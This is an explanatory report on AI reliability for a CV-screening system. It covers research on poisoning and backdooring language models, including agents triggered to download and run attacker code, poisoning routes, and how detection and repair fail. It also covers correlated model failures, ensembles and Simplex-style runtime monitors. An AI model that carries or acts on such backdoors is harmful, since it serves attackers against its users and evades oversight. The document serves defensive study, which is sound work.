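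In another set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. One of the backdoored models scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests.

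The fine-tuning results matter more to a company that builds a screener on somebody else's model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For *b* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, they fitted this formula to its success rate:

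success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86ᵇ).

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000, so a hundred times more data lowers the attack's predicted success by only 12 points. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but the weak influence of *n* is clear from the runs themselves.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. This happened slowly after pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text), but a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced them almost to zero. Training on examples that taught the exact opposite of the backdoor worked faster. After 100 examples in which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered German questions in English, the language-switching trigger worked less than 30% of the time. But a provider can't write such examples without knowing what the backdoor does.

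Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not show that their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

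### Harder behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in working agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent would issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

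The backdoor survived all three clean stages. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols inside an unrelated task, the largest model issued the command for 10.5% of prompts. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt was lower. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

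These results make the threat more serious, but they also suggest that the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed are not a general threshold. A poisoned share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The main experiments used the same amount of data for every model, so they can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

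*SilentCall* (2026) addresses that question for fine-tuning. It describes 161 runs testing whether a model with 4 billion parameters would learn to make hidden calls to outside tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number was about ten times higher. Near the threshold, chance differences between training runs decided the outcome, so a provider can't treat any fixed number of bad records as safe.

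### Who can reach the data

An attacker first has to get poisoned data into the training set. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 at least 0.01% of each of ten popular datasets was available this way for $60 a year or less. For the dataset of 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000 pictures, far more than the 1,000 in their experiment. They bought some of the domain names, served no pictures, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

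Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the site publishes regular snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate does not account for limits on how fast one person can edit, so the practical figure is probably much lower. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the separate attack that uses expired domain names.

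Attackers could also poison training data through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. In a simulation, text extraction preserved 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training text. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%. By that estimate, someone would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned comments into the data, which is feasible with automated accounts. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have much less effect.

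The maker of a CV screener trains it on hiring records rather than the open web, so fewer outsiders can tamper with the data. But the dataset is also far smaller, and a supplier or contractor who can add a hundred records may have enough access to carry out an attack. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicalities of poisoning fine-tuning data much less than those of poisoning web data.

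### Records, hashes and waiting periods

Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning. Prevention starts with provenance records, which list where each item of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. Good records also help a provider respond if a supplier turns out to be dishonest, because the provider can find and suspend every model trained on that supplier's data instead of having to suspect all its models.

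Integrity hashes protect data after somebody has recorded it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different code. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every picture, the download tool can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now list such hashes.

Site owners often resize or re-save pictures for harmless reasons, and a strict hash check rejects these pictures too. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore have thrown away 62% of the surviving pictures. A more tolerant hash would accept a resized picture, but attackers can design pictures to fool it. The company that makes the screener can avoid most of this loss by storing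 its own copy of the data. A matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash, so a record that the supplier invented before then will still match.

A waiting period helps prevent poisoning through sources that anyone can edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held each article for a day instead of five minutes before adding it to a snapshot, editors would catch 90% of malicious edits rather than 50%. A longer wait doesn't help with edits that look reasonable, or with articles that few people watch.

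### Searching the data for poison

Reading a sample by hand is a weak check for poisoned data. If 90 of 100,000 hiring records are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing none of them. A reviewer who does see one may not recognise it, because an invented record may look like any other.

Developers of large models use automatic filters to remove spam, repetition and badly written text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of genuine ones survived these filters, so the filters hardly distinguished between them. Having another model rewrite the text removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning.

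Outlier detection looks for training examples that differ from the rest. Spectral signatures, a method Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, compares the trained model's internal representations of the examples, each of which is a long list of numbers. Poisoned examples share a trigger that clean examples with the same label lack, which tends to shift their representations in a common direction. For each label, the method finds the direction in which the representations vary most, discards the examples furthest along it and trains a new model on the rest. It worked well on small image datasets. It fails when the shift is no larger than the ordinary variation, which is likely if the poisoned examples are few or the attacker has disguised them.

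Poisoned data may show no visible sign of tampering. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text never mentions the trait. The poison still worked after each of the 11 defences they tested on the data, including one in which a different model paraphrased every example. It could also plant behaviour that a password triggers. This matters to providers who train on AI-written text, and Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data.

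### Inspecting the trained model

The largest test of such inspections was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020, and teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

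Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The search is like an attack on a single image, but the same change has to work on many inputs at once. Making a clean model classify every picture of a cat as a dog should take a large change, so if a small patch is enough, it may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, though it takes far more computation. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

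Microsoft has had better results with a scanner that reconstructs triggers in language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Such tests can also include only backdoors that somebody already knows about. In one TrojAI round for language models, the organisers required every planted trigger to work more than 95% of the time. A backdoor as unreliable as the rare-string one in the agent experiment might be harder to find.

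An inspection may also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that misbehaves when a prompt starts with a particular tag about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, which would give an investigator a useful lead, but none of them set off the backdoor, so the investigator would still lack proof.

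False alarms are hard to define because models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass. If a screener overvalues one phrase, inspection can't show whether the cause was poisoned or clean records, but the provider has to repair the screener either way.

### Removing a backdoor

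The surest way to deal with a poisoning attack is to discard the model and train a new one on clean data. Retraining requires knowing which data are clean, and it is extremely expensive for a large language model, so providers would prefer to repair the model they have.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results in repairing poisoned models. It greatly weakened the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, but in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked for 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The clean training may have taught the agent how to use a computer without contradicting the poisoned examples. The effect of model size is also unclear. Larger agents had stronger backdoors, but when Graf and colleagues used planted comments to make models favour one brand over another, larger models lost more of the effect after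 clean instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger.

Another idea is to find the part of the model that responds to the trigger and switch it off. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that change language after a trigger. They found internal features that distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Yet switching off the features that reacted most reliably rarely stopped the change of language, so the features that best detect a trigger are not necessarily the best ones to switch off.

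Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Repairs can reduce the risk, but the provider can't be certain that the backdoor is gone. Unless the provider knows the trigger, a test after the repair can miss the backdoor just as a test before it could.

### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Some poisoned data may get past every check, so the provider also needs to "control for" it, which under the draft cybersecurity standard means limiting the consequences. Hu and colleagues favour this approach for agents. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a harmful command, and the surrounding system can block it with a list of permitted actions or ask a person to approve it.

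*SilentCall* describes a two-step check in which a fast classifier examines every tool call and sends the most suspicious ones to a second model that considers the context. In its test, the classifier sent 42.9% of calls to the second model. Checking nearly half of all actions twice would make an agent noticeably slower and more expensive.

When the harm comes from what a model writes, the provider can check the text instead. Alber and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published a test of this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%, while results on standard language tests did not change.

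Their defence compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful answers, it would therefore miss about 8 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones. The method requires no knowledge of how the poison got in or whether there is a trigger, but it can only check claims that the database covers.

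A CV screener is harder to protect in this way because a harmful score looks like an ordinary one, and no database lists which applicants would have done well. Voting among separately trained models can limit the effect of a few poisoned records, but each model then has less data to train on.

### Models from public repositories

Many providers download a pre-trained model from a public repository and adapt it. The Act calls tampering with such a component "model poisoning". An attacker can do this without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false medical facts, while the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The experiment covered 1,025 such facts.

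Some older file formats for models can run code when opened, so they can spread conventional malware. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but they do not protect against backdoors, which also consist only of numbers.

A hash or digital signature can confirm that the provider has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest or that its training data were clean. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. TrojAI therefore concentrated on finished models, which are often all a buyer has to examine.

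Fine-tuning a downloaded model on carefully checked hiring records may not remove a backdoor either, since the agent backdoors survived three stages of clean training. The provider may have to rely on the supplier's records of how it built the model. A company that buys a model can ask for those records in its contract, but a free download often comes with only a licence.

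## Backup systems and the failures they share

A backup helps because two components rarely fail at the same time. Suppose the CV screener's file reader fails on one CV in 1,000, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, meaning that one reader's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail on one CV in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

But both readers might run on a server that overheats, or use a software library with the same bug. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause makes several redundant components fail together. The usual way to include it in the calculation is the beta-factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If β is 10%, the two readers fail together with a probability of

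0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000.

The pair is now only ten times as reliable as a single reader, instead of a thousand times. Shared failures make up over 99% of the total, and the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component, so a third reader would hardly help. Reducing β to 5% would help more, as the pair would then fail about once in 20,000 CVs.

IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β, covering topics such as physical separation and staff training. The result lies between 0.5% and 5% for the part that makes the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the decision. Rausand and Lundteigen list several criticisms of the checklist, including ambiguous questions and unexplained scores. It is also meant for conventional safety equipment, so a provider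 has no reason to expect β for two AI models to fall within these ranges.

### What each kind of backup covers

| Backup | Example for the CV screener | Guards against | Does not guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | The same model on a second server | A server crash | The model's own errors |
| Diverse design | A model from another developer | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
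| Voting | Three different models, with the majority deciding | An error by any one model | The same error by two models |
| Standby | A second file reader that starts when a check finds text missing | Failures that the check detects | Failures that the check misses |
| Simpler non-AI fallback | Fixed rules about required qualifications, or recruiters reading CVs | Most faults peculiar to the model | Damaged CVs or a wrong job description |

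An identical copy can sometimes protect against software faults too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software. The second copy protected the system from 82% of software failures, because many bugs appear only when a computer's memory is in an unusual state, and the two computers were rarely in the same state. But when a model wrongly rejects an electrician's CV, the error comes from the model's weights and the CV, so an exact copy with the same input and settings will make the same error.

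The one-in-a-million figure applies only if a single working component is enough. With three voting components, the system fails when any two fail, which happens about three times in a million if failures are independent. A disagreement between only two components reveals a fault but not which component is right.

For a classifier, the choice of backup also depends on which kind of error it is meant to prevent. Suppose each of two models rejects 20% of suitable applicants and passes 3% of unsuitable ones, and their errors are independent. If an application goes forward whenever either model accepts it, only 4% of suitable applicants are rejected, but 5.9% of unsuitable ones pass. Requiring both models to accept would have the opposite effect. A nuclear reactor can use the "either one" rule to shut itself down because an unnecessary shutdown does little harm, but a recruiter has to care about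 both errors.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. By the mid-1980s, Airbus and the Swedish railways were running pairs of separately written programs. Engineers hoped that such programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

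Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the 241 results from each version in each case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

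Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases, and the difference is far too large to be chance. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to an incomplete understanding of geometry, not to the specification. Every common fault they found in a first analysis involved programs from both Virginia and California, so having students in two places did not help.

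Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Identical faults had been rare in the critics' own experiment. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote then still goes wrong. They also found no evidence that the critics had ever tested for independence.

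The best answer to the objection about method came from a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The objection about scale is stronger, because the 27 programs had at most about 1,000 lines each, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

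Their experiment showed a large benefit from redundancy, although it is often cited as a case against it. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million cases and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut failures by more than 90%, but a provider that assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40. However, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

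### Why separate work leads to shared failures

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained how programs can fail together even if their developers never influence one another. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*, which measures how difficult that input is. A single program fails on a random input with a probability equal to the average of θ. For one given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore

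average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the separate failure probabilities. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failures more common than the first term alone would give.

Suppose 99% of CVs are simple enough that no file reader fails on them, but each reader has a 10% chance of failing on any of the rest. Each reader fails on one CV in 1,000 overall. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of CVs, or one in 10,000. This matches the result for a beta-factor of 10%, even though the readers share no component and their developers worked separately.

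Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to developers who deliberately use different methods, A and B. An input may then be difficult for one method but not the other, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

average of θA × average of θB + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose reader A fails only on two-column CVs and reader B only on scanned ones. If no CV is both, the readers never fail together, and the pair does better than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. A smaller positive covariance is a more realistic aim, and it still makes deliberate diversity worthwhile when the methods are about equally good.

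Diversity can also make joint failures more common if one method is much worse than the other. Suppose reader B fails on 20% of the CVs that are difficult for reader A and on 30% of all others. The two have very different weaknesses, but they fail together on one CV in 5,000, twice as often as two readers of type A. Keeping teams apart can also make it harder to find mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find such mistakes.

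In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI programmers. They gave the same specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. When two programs from different coding tools both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in more than half of the pairs.

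Ron and colleagues report that having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and conclude that the technique is useful. But the averages exaggerate the benefit because one program failed 10,469 times. Leaving it out would have lowered the single-program average to about 173 without any voting. The proportion that never failed rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of voting groups. Most of the groups that failed did so about 400 times, as one would expect when two members have the same fault.

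The benefit also varies in other experiments with AI-written code. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that it depends strongly on the specification, the programming language and how the code was generated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models produced less than half the gain expected if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the language or the prompt.

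### Attacks that work on several models

A deliberate attack can also be a shared cause of failure. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one image classifier also fooled others, including networks with a different design and networks trained on a separate half of the data. A likely reason for this effect, called transfer, is that models trained for the same task learn to rely on the same weak clues, so a change that reverses those clues for one model also reverses them for another.

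Transfer allows someone to attack a system they have never seen. An applicant could test hidden text on a freely available model and send the most effective version to an employer. If the employer's main and backup models are built on similar language models, the text may raise the applicant's score in both.

An attacker who can test against both models does not need an attack on one to transfer to the other. The attacker can search for a change that fools both by raising the sum of their losses. If each model resists 95% of a fixed collection of hidden texts, multiplying the two failure rates suggests that one text in 400 would get past both. That figure may be roughly right for texts chosen at random, but it does not apply to an attacker who keeps searching until one works.

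In 2017, Warren He and colleagues attacked combinations of defences, including one that joined three separately published detectors of adversarial examples. An adaptive attack fooled every combination with only small changes to the images. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including an ensemble (a group of models that decide together) whose members were trained to differ from one another. Adding defences can still make an attack more laborious, but a provider must attack the whole combination to find out how much more.

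The same poisoned data can reach several models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that developers train on overlapping public texts and often adapt their models from a common base. Two screeners from different brands may therefore contain the same backdoor. The certified voting schemes for poisoned data prevent this by training each model on separate data, but buyers of ready-made language models cannot do that.

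### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors when nobody is attacking them. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

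Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A provider that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get one of the pairs most likely to make the same errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is the closest available evidence for the CV screener, but it probably overstates the models' shared faults. If the human rater misjudged a CV, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

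They then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, and even perfect screeners would all have rejected them. But a suitable applicant whom one model misjudges also has much less chance of being judged correctly by another.

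Evidence from other tasks also suggests that models share failures, though the correlations need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. On multiple-choice tests, some of the agreement between models has nothing to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended mostly on one small model.

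Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so the vote often went against those that were right. The weaker models' votes also counted as much as the best model's, but that alone would not explain the result, since a majority vote among 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

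A provider could try to choose models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure difference with an ordinary file compressor. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

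If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 600 bytes together, the distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they had no patterns in common, they would compress to 900 bytes together, and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then subtract the effect of the answers' length and mix of characters, which they estimate by shuffling the characters.

Tieman and Markou applied this measure to the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Pairs that differed more also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is real but small, which they suggest is partly because the models, from 20 providers, are so alike. The measure could help a provider decide which models to test together, but it can't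 replace the test because it doesn't show how often a particular pair fails together on CVs.

### Measuring a backup before relying on it

A provider needs to measure how often the backup works when the main model fails. Suppose it runs both models on 2,000 CVs for which it knows the right decision, and each model gets 100 wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only about five of the same CVs. If they are both wrong on 60, the backup can correct at most 40 of the main model's 100 errors, and only if someone notices each disagreement and can tell which model is right. With a sample of 100 errors, the 40% estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

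*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) directly measures shared failures in AI-written programs, and the gain from voting, using 12 models and 224 problems. Differences in brand name, programming language or style of answer are at best indirect evidence that systems fail independently.

A lower failure rate takes far more tests to demonstrate. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. By the same calculation, showing that two file readers fail together no more than once in a million CVs would take about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. A provider that can't run that many tests has no basis for claiming that rate, however reliable each reader is by itself.

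The provider should also keep the results for each cause of failure separate, because two models may fail independently on intact CVs but together on scanned ones, or whenever an applicant adds hidden text. To test attacks, the testers need to target both models at once. The tests also have to cover anything the two models share, such as a single file reader. A supplier may replace the model behind its service, so the provider has to repeat the measurements each time this happens.

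Recruiters who read CVs by hand do not depend on the file reader or the language model, so for many faults they are a better backup than a second model. But the model learned from past hiring decisions, so if recruiters undervalued certain applicants then, both the model and the recruiters who step in for it may make the same mistake. Comparing the model's judgements with the recruiters' would not reveal this.

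## Fail-safe design: monitors and safe states

A fail-safe plan needs a way to detect failures and a decision about what to do when one occurs. Recruiters who can read CVs by hand are a useful backup only if they are told when to start. When the screener's file reader drops a column, no error message appears, so nobody would know to call them.

The plan starts with operating limits, such as "CVs in English or German that contain dates and at least one job or qualification". A runtime monitor, which checks the system while it is in use, compares each CV with these limits. A decision rule sets when to react, perhaps after ten violations in an hour. The screener then moves to its safe state, in which it stops sending scores and puts new CVs in the recruiters' queue. The plan also needs to specify who may restart the screener, what they must check first, and whether they have to rescore the CVs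 scored before the alarm. Recital 75 of the AI Act mentions interrupting a system at predetermined boundaries but not restarting it.

### Stopping or carrying on

A train's air brakes are a classic fail-safe design. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a pipe bursts and the pressure drops, the train stops. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. After certain failures, for example, an Airbus loses some of its automatic protections, but the pilots can still steer it.

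Even a train is not always safest at a standstill. If a carriage catches fire in a long tunnel, the driver should usually try to leave the tunnel before stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives other examples of safe states. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel, so it only gives the crew time to find a better solution.

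A product can combine both designs. The CV screener's model can fail safe while recruiters keep the hiring service going.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design for a monitored backup is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that has been verified, and a switch between them. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises the argument that reliability depends less on how much the components differ than on having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it doesn't have to perform as well as the advanced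 one.

Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast new component sorts the list, and a short program checks the result before anyone uses it. If the result is wrong, a slow but proven method sorts the list again, so the final list is correct whatever the new component does.

Moving machines are harder to protect because a controller can't undo a command after a crash. The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which no controller can save even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

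For a car that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance *d* is

√(2 × *a* × *d*).

With *a* = 8 and a wall 25 metres away, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, the car covers another 2 metres, so at that speed the switch must act at least 27 metres from the wall.

Many times a second, the monitor takes the advanced controller's next command, predicts where it would lead, and checks whether the simple controller could recover from there. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The check must also account for the simple controller's limits. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets the switching angle below the point at which the simple controller's commands would reach their maximum strength, so that it still has its full range of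 control when it takes over.

Sometimes engineers can't verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that replaces this verification with checks during operation, and proves that it is safe. In the paper's simulations, neural networks avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof still depends on a correct model of how the aircraft move.

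According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues' *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network, and it retrains the network after it proposes something unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" systems, which wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Returning control immediately can make a machine switch back and forth rapidly. A latch is probably better for the screener, since a few intact CVs in a row don't prove that somebody has repaired the file reader.

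### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on two machines, each controlled by a neural network. One was a motor-driven arm that balances a pole. They calculated an index that is near 0 when the pole is steady and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is certain to recover. The backup took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After a strong push, the pole drifted towards a fall under the network's control, and the backup steadied it.

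The other machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. As an obstacle came closer, its monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course. The monitor and the backup ran separately from the network, with no internet access, so an attacker who reached the network could not switch them off.

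These runs show that the mechanism works on real machines, but Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates. They also left out the one-step prediction for the pole. A single bad command could in principle push the pole beyond recovery, though this never happened in their tests.

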